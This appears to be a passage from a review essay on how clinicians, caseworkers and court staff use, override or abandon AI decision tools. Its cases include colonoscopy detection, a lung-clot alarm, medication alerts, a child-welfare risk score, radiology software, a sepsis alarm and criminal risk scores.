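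If Lee and Moray are right, a doctor who notices that her skill has declined should also rely on AI more. If she doesn't notice, she may still catch fewer of the software's mistakes, which would give her less reason to distrust it. Either way, she would come to depend on the software, whereas the claim about skill loss predicts that she would stop using it.

"Dependence" can mean that doctors work less well without the tool, or that they choose to use it more often. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* uses the first meaning when it describes lower detection after AI use as a possible dependence effect, which the Polish study may have found. None of the colonoscopy studies described so far could show whether doctors choose the tool more often after using it. The Polish software switched itself on and off, the Norwegian researchers decided when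 each doctor had AI, and in Japan it depended on the room. The veterans' study compared facilities by whether they had the devices, regardless of how each doctor used them.

Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, did look at whether doctors choose to use AI. They interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used it in colonoscopy, and most of those late in their careers had decided to stop. These doctors said it offered little benefit and its constant alerts distracted them. Experienced doctors often said it rarely found a polyp they had overlooked. Several of those who had stopped tried the software again every few months to see whether it had improved, but still found it disruptive. Doctors early in their careers relied on it more and described it as extra eyes.

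The doctors who gave up the tool seem to have been the ones who felt they did not need it, and they complained about false alarms and wasted attention. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from 13 people and includes no measurements of skill. Barkun and colleagues also think that older doctors may find it harder to take in the extra signals, which would make age as important as expertise.

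If the pattern is general, it complicates the measurement of deskilling. Suppose that skilled doctors drop a tool and less skilled doctors keep it. A researcher who later compares the two groups without the tool will find that its users perform worse, even if the tool has not reduced anyone's skill. Comparing the same doctors before and after they use the tool avoids this problem, which is an advantage of both the Polish and the Norwegian designs.

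At least one organisation has given up AI in colonoscopy because of measured performance, but it measured the tool's benefit, not doctors' skill after using it. Zhou reports that her unit at Stanford dropped a detection device after a three-month trial. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with the device and 41.8% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Worry about losing skill may lead people to limit their use of a tool more often than to abandon it. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule regular periods of work or simulation without AI, and to track each doctor's results with and without it. Doctors on such a schedule would leave the software off for part of the week so that they could safely use it for the rest. The editorial on the veterans' study raised the question of whether trainees should have AI at all, and if so, when.

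## Usage records from deployed tools

Usage records from tools in everyday work can show whether people choose a tool more or less often over time, which the colonoscopy measurements cannot. Some records cover years of real cases.

### An alarm for lung clots

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs that kills over 30% of untreated patients. A large US academic health system installed the tool at eight sites, starting with three in August and September 2019 and finishing in July 2022. The researchers collected 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read between 2012 and 2024. Just over half of the scans were done after the tool was installed, and the AI's result is available for 53,880 of those.

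When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with the key image and a heat map of the suspicious area. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey mark. Moving scans up the queue made little difference because radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the tool mostly served as a second check on a scan they were already reading.

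Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84% of the cases the AI flagged and ruled one out in 97% of the cases it cleared. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues infer that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. But the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common, with only the AI flagging a clot in 1.74% of scans and only the radiologist diagnosing one in 1.57%. The agreement rates differ so much mainly because the AI flagged only about one scan in nine.

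Rejecting 16% of flags is not necessarily disuse either. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot and a tool finds 88 of them, the average for such tools in published tests. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 900 patients, or 18 people, it will flag 106 patients in total, about the same share of patients as in these records. A radiologist who never made a mistake would reject the 18 wrong flags, or 17% of all flags.

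### Learning or deference

The share of flags rejected fell from about 30% in the first year to 12% by the second, then roughly levelled off. Throughout, radiologists diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans that the AI had cleared.

The fall could reflect learning. Radiologists find out what happened to flagged patients, and if the tool was usually right, they have good reason to trust it more. It could also mean that radiologists increasingally check flags less carefully and agree out of habit. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that radiologists may see agreeing with the AI as legally safer.

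To tell learning from deference, researchers would need to know which flags were right. In either case radiologists would accept more of the correct flags, but only deferential radiologists would also accept more of the false ones. Follow-up scans don't settle which flags were right. Among patients who had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting a flag, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 65.4% of cases and both found one in 30.8%. These percentages fit a group of only 26 patients, and a clot can form or dissolve within a month.

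Under either explanation, radiologists should also have started diagnosing more clots. The AI flagged 10.7% of scans, so accepting another 18 of every 100 flags would add almost two percentage points to a diagnosis rate of about 10%. The researchers saw no clear change in that rate, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, so they could have missed a rise of that size. Part of the fall may therefore have a different cause. The vendor improved the tool's interface over the period, and the radiologists on the staff changed. The researchers also counted time from the first installation in 2019, so sites that installed the tool later joined the average partway through.

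### Radiologists who still said no

The median rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero, but some radiologists kept rejecting many flags. The rate at the 95th percentile, which only one radiologist in 20 exceeded, fell from about 65% at the start to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the most sceptical radiologists may have deferred too much to the tool for a while and then returned to their own judgment.

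Chance could also produce many of these extreme rates, even if all radiologists judged flags alike. The 85 radiologists who read the fewest scans saw only about 2.4 flags each. A radiologist who sees two flags and has a 16% chance of rejecting each one has a 29% chance of rejecting at least one, which gives a rejection rate of 50% or more.

Experience made no reliable difference to how often radiologists accepted positive flags. Those who had left medical school more than 20 years earlier accepted 80.6%, and those 6 to 10 years out accepted 87.2%, a gap that chance could easily explain. This is further evidence that expertise does not by itself make people reject a tool.

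The tool's records also showed how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the key image in an alert before signing the report. The researchers used this frequency to divide 153 radiologists into four groups.

| Average share of alerts they inspected | Share of positive flags they accepted |
|---|---|
| 8.3% | 80.9% |
| 17.8% | 87.7% |
| 26.3% | 90.9% |
| 44.5% | 80.8% |

Moderate users agreed with the AI most often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think light users skip the alerts and rely on their own reading, while heavy users examine the AI's evidence and find reasons to reject some of it. Moderate users may look at the evidence just enough to confirm what they already think.

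Disagreement might instead lead radiologists to inspect alerts. A radiologist who sees no clot has more reason to check what the AI marked than one who has already found it, so radiologists who often disagree with the AI would also inspect more alerts. Researchers could better separate these explanations by comparing the alerts each radiologist inspected with those she didn't, but only if they also knew what she thought before deciding whether to inspect each one.

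Radiologists did not inspect most of the key images and heat maps, which are the closest thing this tool has to an explanation. This suggests that opacity was not their main objection, although radiologists can usually see a clot themselves and so may not need the AI's reasons.

### When overriding is the right response

Hospitals have kept records of medication alerts for much longer. Poly and colleagues found a wide range of override rates across very different kinds of alerts.

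| What the alert concerns | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Suppose that 92 of every 100 alerts are irrelevant, as they were at the medical centre that rolled back its system. A doctor who judged every alert correctly would override those 92. A doctor who overrode 92 at random would have the same override rate but would miss about seven of the eight important alerts.

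This problem goes beyond the false alarms that any detector of a rare condition produces, because even an accurate alert may not matter. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) found that most of one system's alerts were correct in content, but many were not relevant to the patient. Other alerts appear because of poor design. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that was meant to make staff check the medicines of patients entering hospital, but also went off when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record. Doctors can understand such alerts and still have no reason to act on them, so explanations would not help.

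Irrelevant alerts may still do harm by getting clinicians into the habit of overriding them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that clinicians may then overlook the alerts that could prevent harm. Of the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, five examined harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

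Doctors and other prescribers still override many alerts after unimportant ones are removed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts from primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant ones. Prescribers accepted only 40% of the alerts. The researchers checked 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. Over a quarter of the inappropriate overrides raised patients' risk of low blood pressure or a sharp fall in it.

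Overrides can also follow a sensible pattern. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examines an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, so there was no sign that they were tiring of the alert. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken this type of painkiller before, and the remaining figures imply a rate of only about 4% for everyone else.

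The alert was equally opaque for both groups of patients, so opacity can't explain that difference. Clinicians seem to have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before could take it again, one of the most common reasons doctors gave for overrides in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. Past use doesn't prove that the drug is safe for that patient, so some of these overrides may still have been mistakes.

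Doctors' responses also depend on how forceful the alert is. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), a study of one specialist hospital, reports that reminders stopped 0.99% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and mandatory alerts stopped 96.9%. Some of this gap is appropriate, since the hospital used reminders for some of the less risky problems. But a low override rate is not evidence of trust, because a doctor who complies with a mandatory alert may still disagree with it.

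### A fault that exposed good overrides

Researchers usually have to ask reviewers whether an override was right, but the reviewers may disagree or know too little about the case. A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers another way to check.

Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records such as the family's past contact with welfare services and the courts. If the tool rates a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labels the report a mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

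The fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incorrect histories. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out what each score should have been, so they could compare the displayed score with the corrected one, which workers never saw. If workers had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the corrected score was.

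Workers were more likely to depart from the score when it was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the score was too low and about 30% otherwise. They sent 66% of the reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

The results of the investigations support these decisions. When workers sent reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15 for investigation, investigators offered services to the family in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

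Workers took some account of the tool. Before the tool was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such reports. The share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

Workers could have produced these results without noticing that any score was faulty. They could read the family's records, which were correct, and listen to the caller. If they based their decisions on both the score and this other information, they would depart from the score more often when it was wrong. They also corrected better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Except at the highest scores, they were not clearly less likely to investigate when a score was too high.

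The corrected score is only what the tool would have displayed without the fault, and it too can be wrong about a family, even when the tool's data are right.

The tool gave no reasons for its scores, yet workers kept using it and did not always follow it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original records was a key reason. They also point out that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and that people hired later might not do as well. They are unsure whether explanations would have helped, because seeing the tool's inputs might have revealed the fault but might also have discouraged workers from checking the records.

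### Summaries that doctors stopped opening

In 2026, a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tracked clinicians' use of a new AI tool month by month. The tool, made by the health records company Epic, summarises a patient's chart before an outpatient visit. Chin, Zhu, Vangala and colleagues published the trial's primary paper as a preprint on medRxiv in August 2026. According to the trial's registration, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, UCLA planned to randomly assign 284 clinicians to the tool or their usual practice for 90 days before the health system offered the tool to everyone.

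Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that clinicians used 14.2% of the 74,474 summaries an AI tool automatically produced. The share of clinicians who used the tool at all in a month fell from 88.7% to 66.2%. The share of summaries they used fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third.

About half of the second fall came from clinicians who stopped using the tool, and half from those who continued but opened fewer of their summaries. This estimate assumes that users and non-users had about the same number of summaries each. On that assumption, those still using the tool opened about 24% of their summaries in the first month and 16% in the third. Had they continued at 24%, the overall share opened would have fallen only to 16%.

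Using fewer summaries is not necessarily a loss. A doctor may not need one for a patient she has known for years, and she may learn to save the tool for new patients with long histories. Curiosity probably also raised use in the first month. Three months of data are not enough to show whether use would have levelled off.

It is also unclear whether clinicians who stopped using the tool gave up anything valuable. Those with the tool reported a task load 27.4 points lower on a 400-point scale, and slightly less burnout. But they knew they had the tool, which may have influenced their answers, and it saved them an average of only 1.2 seconds per visit. Of these clinicians, 57.1% raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations. That would fit the claim that visible errors drive people away only if the clinicians who raised concerns were also the ones who stopped, and we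 can't tell that from these totals.

The same kind of tool can do well in a different setting. *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (Lin, 2026), a doctor's notes from a conference presentation, describes chart summaries at the Hartford health system. Outpatient use dropped quickly there too, but hospital ward staff were delighted because the tool drafted exactly the account of a patient's stay that they wanted. The notes give no figures. If the summaries were equally opaque to both groups, the difference probably came from how well the tool suited their work.

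Professionals sometimes keep using a tool, as the emergency clinicians did with their note-drafting software. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an AI assistant that answers questions about patients' records at a European university hospital. Over five months, 1,028 people used it, and more than half of clinicians used it at least weekly.

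Even there, use per person was lower than in the pilot. The 28 doctors in the one-month pilot averaged 17 conversations each with the assistant, while the hospital-wide average was about three a month. The pilot doctors may have been unusually keen, and some of the later users probably joined partway through. A hospital that predicted use from such a pilot would probably greatly overestimate it.

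### Reasons that nobody recorded

Usage records often lack people's reasons, even when the software asks for them. In two Saudi hospitals, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million alerts, of which staff overrode 95%. They gave no reason for 37.7%. The system produced more than three alerts for every medicine staff ordered for an inpatient, so typing a reason each time would have been a lot of work.

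The software limits the reasons doctors can give. The common reasons that Poly and colleagues list, such as "will monitor", mostly defend the prescription. None of them is that the doctor couldn't see why the alert appeared, wanted to make the decision herself or feared losing skill. But menus for recording why a prescription is safe are unlikely to include those options, so their absence is weak evidence that such motives are rare.

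There is even less information about people who stop using a tool. The log records overrides, sometimes with a reason, but has no entry for a doctor who no longer opens her summaries. Yuksel also found that users volunteered less feedback once the hospital assistant became routine. A hospital that wants to know why use is falling therefore has to find the people who stopped and ask them, or watch them at work.

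## Observation of professionals at work with opaque tools

Lebovitz and colleagues watched Dr. C and other breast radiologists dismiss the software's marks. They also observed two other departments at the same hospital, and in one of them radiologists regularly changed their reports because of an equally opaque tool.

The fieldwork began in January 2019 and lasted ten months. The researchers spent more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists, took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews. Because this was a teaching hospital, radiologists often explained their thinking aloud to trainees, so the researchers heard many of their reasons without asking.

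The tools in all three departments used neural networks, had performed well in published tests and gave no explanation for their results. Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at a tool's result, and the two differed in most cases. In all three departments, these unexplained disagreements made radiologists less certain. Dr. D, who estimated the age of children's bones, doubted herself: "Maybe it's just me and I don't know how to read bone ages."

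### How the lung radiologists questioned a result

The chest radiologists were looking for nodules, small growths in the lung that are sometimes cancer. A CT scan shows the chest as a series of slices, in which a nodule appears as a small white circle, as do hundreds of harmless things such as blood vessels. Radiologists scrolled through thicker slices for an overview and then through one-millimetre slices. A circle that continued along a path from slice to slice was probably a vessel, while one that disappeared abruptly was probably a nodule.

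After this search, the radiologist clicked an icon and the software drew circles around the nodules it had detected. Sometimes it left out a nodule that she had found, but more often it marked places she had not. She then investigated the disagreement:

1. She zoomed in on the marked spot and scrolled back and forth to examine the tissue around it.
2. She changed the contrast of the image to judge the spot's size, shape and density.
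3. She looked at the patient's earlier scans to see whether the spot had changed.
4. She compared what she had found with her original opinion, and then accepted the mark, rejected it or combined the two views.

Dr. T was puzzled by three marks in places he had not flagged. He examined them, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Dr. F quickly rejected two marks because he recognised them as bits of bone that can look like nodules.

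Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps "AI interrogation practices", although the radiologists examined the scan rather than the software. They learned whether a marked spot was a nodule, which they needed to know for the report, but never why the software had marked it.

The steps took extra time, though the researchers do not report how much. It must have varied, since Dr. F needed only moments for his two pieces of bone. He thought it was "worth the extra time". When the software failed to load one afternoon, Dr. V messaged the technician, phoned him and worked on another case while she waited. She eventually finished the report without the software, but was reluctant to do so because it had occasionally found something real that she had missed.

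Radiologists did not investigate when the software agreed with them. They felt relieved and moved on, and Dr. W said that if neither she nor the software saw a nodule, "we're good". Agreement is less reassuring if the radiologist and the software tend to miss the same nodules. Suppose a radiologist misses 10% of nodules and the software misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only 2%. But if the software also misses every nodule that she does, perhaps because ribs hide them, together they will miss 10%, and its agreement should give her no extra reassurance.

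### What the other two departments did

The breast radiologists each saw over 100 patients on a typical day. When the software marked something they had judged normal, they glanced at the spot and usually dismissed it, which Dr. G called "blowing it off". Over the years, they had seen it mark many scars and harmless calcifications. The absence of a mark was not much use to them either. Dr. I explained that she could not cancel a biopsy of an area that worried her just because the software had not marked it. Some radiologists thought the software could help with very dense breast tissue, where calcifications are hard to see.

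They still kept clicking the button to display the results, so a log of clicks would have shown heavy use of a tool that had almost no influence on diagnoses. The hospital may also have had a financial reason to keep the tool, because the US government had required insurers since 2003 to pay for the use of such tools in breast screening.

The children's radiologists estimated bone age by comparing an X-ray of a child's hand with a textbook that had one standard image for each year. They considered this a simple task and had welcomed a tool that could do it. The tool entered its own estimate in the report before the radiologist opened the case, and it gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months. The radiologists worked in whole years and could not understand how the tool could be so precise.

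In one case, Dr. D put a boy's bone age between 8 and 9, and the tool put it close to 10. To find out why, she looked again at the same X-ray and textbook, but she learned nothing new and kept her estimate. The researchers found in published material that the algorithm could map the parts of an X-ray that mattered most to its result, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

Ignoring this tool may have done little harm. In published tests, its results matched radiologists' more than 95% of the time on whether a child's bone age was normal. At this hospital, its estimates of the age itself were close to theirs in only about a third of cases. Both figures could be right, because two estimates can differ by a year and both fall within the normal range.

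Lebovitz and colleagues write that radiologists in these two departments either ignored the tools or accepted their results without much reflection. In most of the cases they describe, radiologists ignored the tools, so there is less evidence for unreflective acceptance. Accepting results this way would have been easiest in the bone age department, where a radiologist could leave the tool's estimate in the report. If this did occur, people faced with the same kind of opacity investigated results, dismissed them or accepted them unthinkingly.

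### Why the departments differed

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Many CT slices | Several views of each breast | One X-ray of the hand |
| Radiologists' main doubt | Whether they had found every nodule | Whether an abnormality was cancer | Little doubt |
| Tool's output | A circle around a spot | A shape over a spot | An age in years and months |
| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the spot and often revised the report | Glanced at the spot and dismissed it | Rechecked the X-ray and kept their estimate |

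Radiologists in all three departments had similar, mostly positive attitudes to AI, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways, so neither a general dislike of AI nor experience can explain the difference. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three other factors: how far a tool reduces radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they have, and how much they can learn from their other equipment.

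The kind of doubt each professional had seems especially important. The chest radiologists mainly feared missing a nodule, and a circle showed them where to look. The breast radiologists worried more about whether an abnormality was malignant, and a shape drawn over it did not help them decide. A bone age of 11 years and 8 months did not show Dr. D where to look. All three outputs were unexplained, but the chest radiologists could check theirs most easily.

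Other doctors say they want an output they can check. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, several radiologists who read chest X-rays said that they formed an opinion, consulted the AI and then went back to the image. One with 18 years of experience said that if the AI flagged something different, "I'll investigate that spot further." A chest X-ray contains far less detail than a CT scan, so people may be able to question a result without a detailed image if the tool shows them where to look. However, these radiologists were describing their habits to an interviewer, and they might have less time to recheck images on a busy day.

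*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a tool that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a video. Its developers had assumed that clinicians wanted technical explanations of the model. Then, during three days observing the clinic, they saw clinicians disagree about one infant and gather around the video to settle it. The developers concluded that the tool should show which parts of the video had raised the risk, so that clinicians could watch those parts again and judge for themselves. One clinician stressed that she would be accountable for the decision.

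The lung department is a partial exception to the argument in *Critical Engagement* that transparent models help doctors question advice and learn from it. Its radiologists questioned an opaque model's advice and sometimes changed their minds, but they could do so only because they could see the evidence in the scan. *Critical Engagement* describes a hypothetical doctor who learns that her AI recommended a different treatment partly because of the patient's ethnicity, which leads her to discover a genetic risk she had overlooked. A circle on a scan could not have shown her that ethnicity was a factor.

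A thousand cases can show in detail how each department worked, but they are much weaker evidence for comparing departments, because there were only three and they differed in disease, images, workload and tool. The lung tool may also have been better than the other two. All three tools had good published results, but nobody measured how often each was right at this hospital.

### A similar tool in Brisbane

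Chest radiologists at a public hospital in Brisbane could also check their tool's results against CT scans, but many found the tool unhelpful. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) is based on 43 interviews with senior radiologists, trainee radiologists and the radiographers who take the scans. The interviews covered the year before the tool arrived, its eight-week rollout and the following year.

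The researchers counted the barriers in each phase and sorted them using Greenhalgh and colleagues' framework. The totals below include a few smaller categories, such as the law and the tool's perceived value.

| Phase | Interviews | Organisational barriers | Technical barriers | Barriers among users | All barriers | Barriers per interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before | 16 | 26 | 12 | 7 | 56 | 3.5 |
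| Rollout | 9 | 14 | 31 | 4 | 55 | 6.1 |
| Year after | 18 | 18 | 41 | 13 | 82 | 4.6 |

Barriers were most common per interview during the rollout, although the total was highest in the last phase, which had the most interviews. The counts are only a rough guide to what mattered, because a trivial annoyance counts as much as a serious fault.

Poor planning was the main concern before the tool arrived, and it continued to cause problems afterwards. One trainee remembered one meeting to announce the tool and no training. Another had not heard of the tool before first encountering it. A radiographer said the department had not told most radiographers about it. Frequent staff changes made this worse, because people left before they had much practice with the tool.

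The tool also performed unevenly. A trainee described its output as "a splatter approach", and a consultant complained that it had circled faeces in the bowel. It added many extra images, in an order that varied from scanner to scanner. Its results could arrive late, and one consultant held back finished reports for hours in case more results came in. Better user training would not have corrected these faults, though it might have taught people which images to skip.

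Hardly anyone complained that they could not see the tool's reasoning. A trainee came closest, saying that "it just gives you pictures with circles" and that its intended use was unclear. In Lee and See's terms, he did not know the tool's purpose, which is different from not understanding its process. The consultant who saw faeces circled didn't need an explanation to know that the tool was wrong. The framework behind the interview questions had no separate heading for opacity, so people may have mentioned it less. But the researchers also identified themes in the transcripts before sorting them, so a common complaint would probably have shown up.

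Liability made the false alarms more time-consuming. One consultant explained that radiologists feel obliged to comment on whatever is on the screen, and that they legally have to review it. Each unnecessary circle therefore created work even for a radiologist who was sure it meant nothing. Another said that reporting every possible dot would produce a ten-page report that nobody would read.

By the final year, enablers (the researchers' term for things that helped adoption) had risen from 18 to 33, and some radiologists used the tool as a second check. One looked for nodules himself and then compared his findings with the tool's. Another usually wrote her report first and seldom changed it afterwards. Other radiologists ignored the tool.

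Naicker and colleagues argue that bad early experiences did lasting damage, because people remained distrustful even after some technical faults had been fixed. This would fit the idea that people react too strongly to visible errors. But they also report that problems with accuracy and speed persisted into the last phase, so some of the distrust may have been a fair response to those problems. Only nine people gave interviews in more than one phase, so it is hard to tell whether individuals held on to a first impression.

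The contrast with the American lung department suggests that, even when radiologists have something to check a mark against, checking is worthwhile only if enough of the marks turn out to be useful. The American department had bought its tool several years earlier, and the vendor had improved it many times, whereas Brisbane was in its first year of use. Accuracy, practice or planning could each explain the difference, and neither study measured its tool's accuracy on site. Radiologists in *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care* asked for a local accuracy test before they started using their tool. Such a test would have helped both the radiologists and the researchers in Brisbane.

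### Trusting a sepsis alarm without understanding it

In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who used TREWS, a machine-learning system for detecting sepsis. TREWS estimates a patient's risk from many measurements and alerts staff, who then confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it. The doctors and nurses worked at a 285-bed American hospital that had introduced the system in its emergency department in late 2017 and on the other wards the following spring.

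None of the 20 fully understood how the system worked. Some wrongly believed that it checked whether each measurement had passed a fixed limit, as the hospital's previous alert had. They trusted it anyway, because they had seen how it behaved with different patients and because colleagues or department heads had recommended it. They also valued studies of its accuracy, and one emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those studies resembled his own. Most did not think that knowing the system's logic in a particular case would change their decisions.

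This counts against the opacity claim, but TREWS was not completely opaque. Its screen listed the measurements it had used and starred the most important ones. Clinicians had little time to look at such details, so the stars were probably not the main source of their trust. They could also examine the patient. The developers had made the system wait for a sign of organ failure before alerting, as clinicians had requested, so there was usually something to find at the bedside.

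Clinicians were less willing to act on an alert before a patient had symptoms. They said they would need evidence from a clinical trial, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient did have sepsis. Like the chest radiologists, they could accept an unexplained result when they had another way to check it. A tool that predicts illness days in advance doesn't give them such a check, so opacity may matter more for tools meant to give the earliest warnings.

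TREWS was also better than the alert it replaced, which had irritated doctors by returning for patients they had already said did not have sepsis. In later data from five hospitals, clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. At other hospitals, fewer than 20% of the patients flagged by rules like the old ones had sepsis. Visible errors evidently did not stop clinicians from using TREWS, perhaps because they compared it with the old alert and were grateful for the improvement.

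These clinicians were not very worried about their autonomy either. They regarded the system as a "second pair of eyes" and the diagnosis as their own. But several worried that regulators might use such systems to impose standard treatment on doctors who disagreed, which is closer to Freidson's concern about who controls the work. The clinicians kept using the system even though several feared that relying on it would weaken clinicians' abilities, and one had already seen colleagues stop assessing patients for themselves.

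The 20 clinicians were likely to favour TREWS. Henry and colleagues recruited people who had used it for at least six months, which excluded anyone who had given it up sooner. The developers had spent months meeting staff and adjusting the system to suit them, which few hospitals could expect from a vendor. One member of the research team was also affiliated with Bayesian Health, a company that sells clinical AI. The interviews therefore show that clinicians can come to trust a system they don't understand, but not how often they do.

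### Court staff who worked around risk scores

Many American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. *Algorithms in practice* (2017), by the sociologist Angèle Christin, compares such courts with online newsrooms. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), she studied three courts in the United States and one in France, and interviewed people including judges, defence lawyers and probation officers. She had earlier observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York.

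Managers often described their organisations as modern and data-driven, but Christin found that many judges and prosecutors did not use the scores. Court staff and journalists limited the effect of algorithms on their work by dragging their feet, gaming the system or criticising it openly. Only the open criticism would be obvious to a manager who checked whether the software was installed.

Opacity was part of the problem in the courts, though in a slightly different sense from the one that troubled Dr. C. Staff doubted that the tools made by private companies were reliable. Their doubt was about the whole tool rather than one score, and published tests might settle it. A former prosecutor objected to the data the tools used, saying "the output is only as good as the input," and preferred to look at what defendants had actually done.

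Opacity looks even less important in the newsrooms. Their software showed how many people had visited an article, how long they had stayed and how often they had shared it. These figures were easy to understand, yet some journalists avoided them on principle, and one found them stressful. They must have had a reason other than opacity, and a likely one is that the figures gave managers a new way to judge their work.

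In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2020) found that police officers in a large city department and legal professionals in a criminal court resented predictive software because they feared deskilling and closer surveillance by managers. They resisted by dragging their feet and obscuring data. This is some of the most direct evidence that fear of deskilling can lead people to resist a tool. However, sociologists often use "deskilling" for work that managers have simplified and taken control of, so the fear may have had more to do with autonomy than with losing an ability. The fears of deskilling and surveillance also occurred together, and fieldwork can't easily show whether either alone would have led to resistance.

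Use is uneven in other courts too. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that qualitative studies consistently find mixed opinions among court staff, some of whom use the scores in pretrial hearings more than others. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a risk tool the state introduced for sentencing in 2020.

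None of this shows that the judges were wrong. Critics argue that risk scores reinforce existing inequalities, and a courtroom observer cannot see whether a defendant would have returned for trial. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a case in which judges systematically departed from a tool's recommendations, reducing some of its potential harms and some of its potential benefits.

### Watching people and asking them

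Observation revealed things that interviews alone would probably have missed. A breast radiologist could truthfully have told an interviewer that she looked at the AI's results for every patient, but an observer in the room saw that she looked only for a moment and changed nothing. Naicker and Henry and their colleagues relied on interviews, so their accounts of how people used the tools depend on memory and candour. People interviewed after the event can also make a habit sound more deliberate than it was.

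Being watched may change how people work. A chest radiologist with a researcher beside her and students behind her may examine a mark more carefully than she would alone at the end of a shift. Ten months is long enough for people to get used to an observer, and the breast radiologists were evidently comfortable dismissing results in front of one. But the reasons radiologists gave aloud were often meant for trainees, and a teacher may prefer to talk about evidence rather than boredom or pride.

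These studies also took place where the tool was still available, so researchers could see people ignore it but couldn't see a hospital decide to remove it. The hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied had kept its mammography software for years, although the radiologists there said it wasn't worth their time.

Future fieldwork could separate some of the causes by changing one thing at a time. For a few weeks, a hospital might give its breast radiologists six minutes per patient instead of three, with the same software. If they began to zoom in on the software's marks and revise their reports, lack of time would have been a large part of the problem. If they kept dismissing the marks, the hospital could next have the software explain them and see whether that changed how the radiologists worked.

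## Systems that were withdrawn or fell out of use

Most evidence about withdrawals comes from company statements, audits, accuracy studies and news reports. Their writers may use the word "failure" both when operators ignore a controller and when a manufacturer drops a product that had few users, although those users liked it.

### Computer control in the pulp mills

Shoshana Zuboff, a social scientist at Harvard, studied eight workplaces for *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), including three computer-controlled pulp mills. Operators who had learned to judge the pulp partly by its feel and smell now sat in a control room, read figures from a screen and changed the process through a computer.

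Lee and See's example of disuse, paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers, comes from Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. Zuboff used observation and interviews, which can't easily show whether the controllers ran the mills better than the operators did.

Her evidence about the operators' reasons is better. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, quotes her description of their "blunt mistrust of the electronic data" and of workers who felt vulnerable, frustrated and no longer in control. Workers also doubted whether their actions had any effect, asking "Have I done anything? How can I be sure?"

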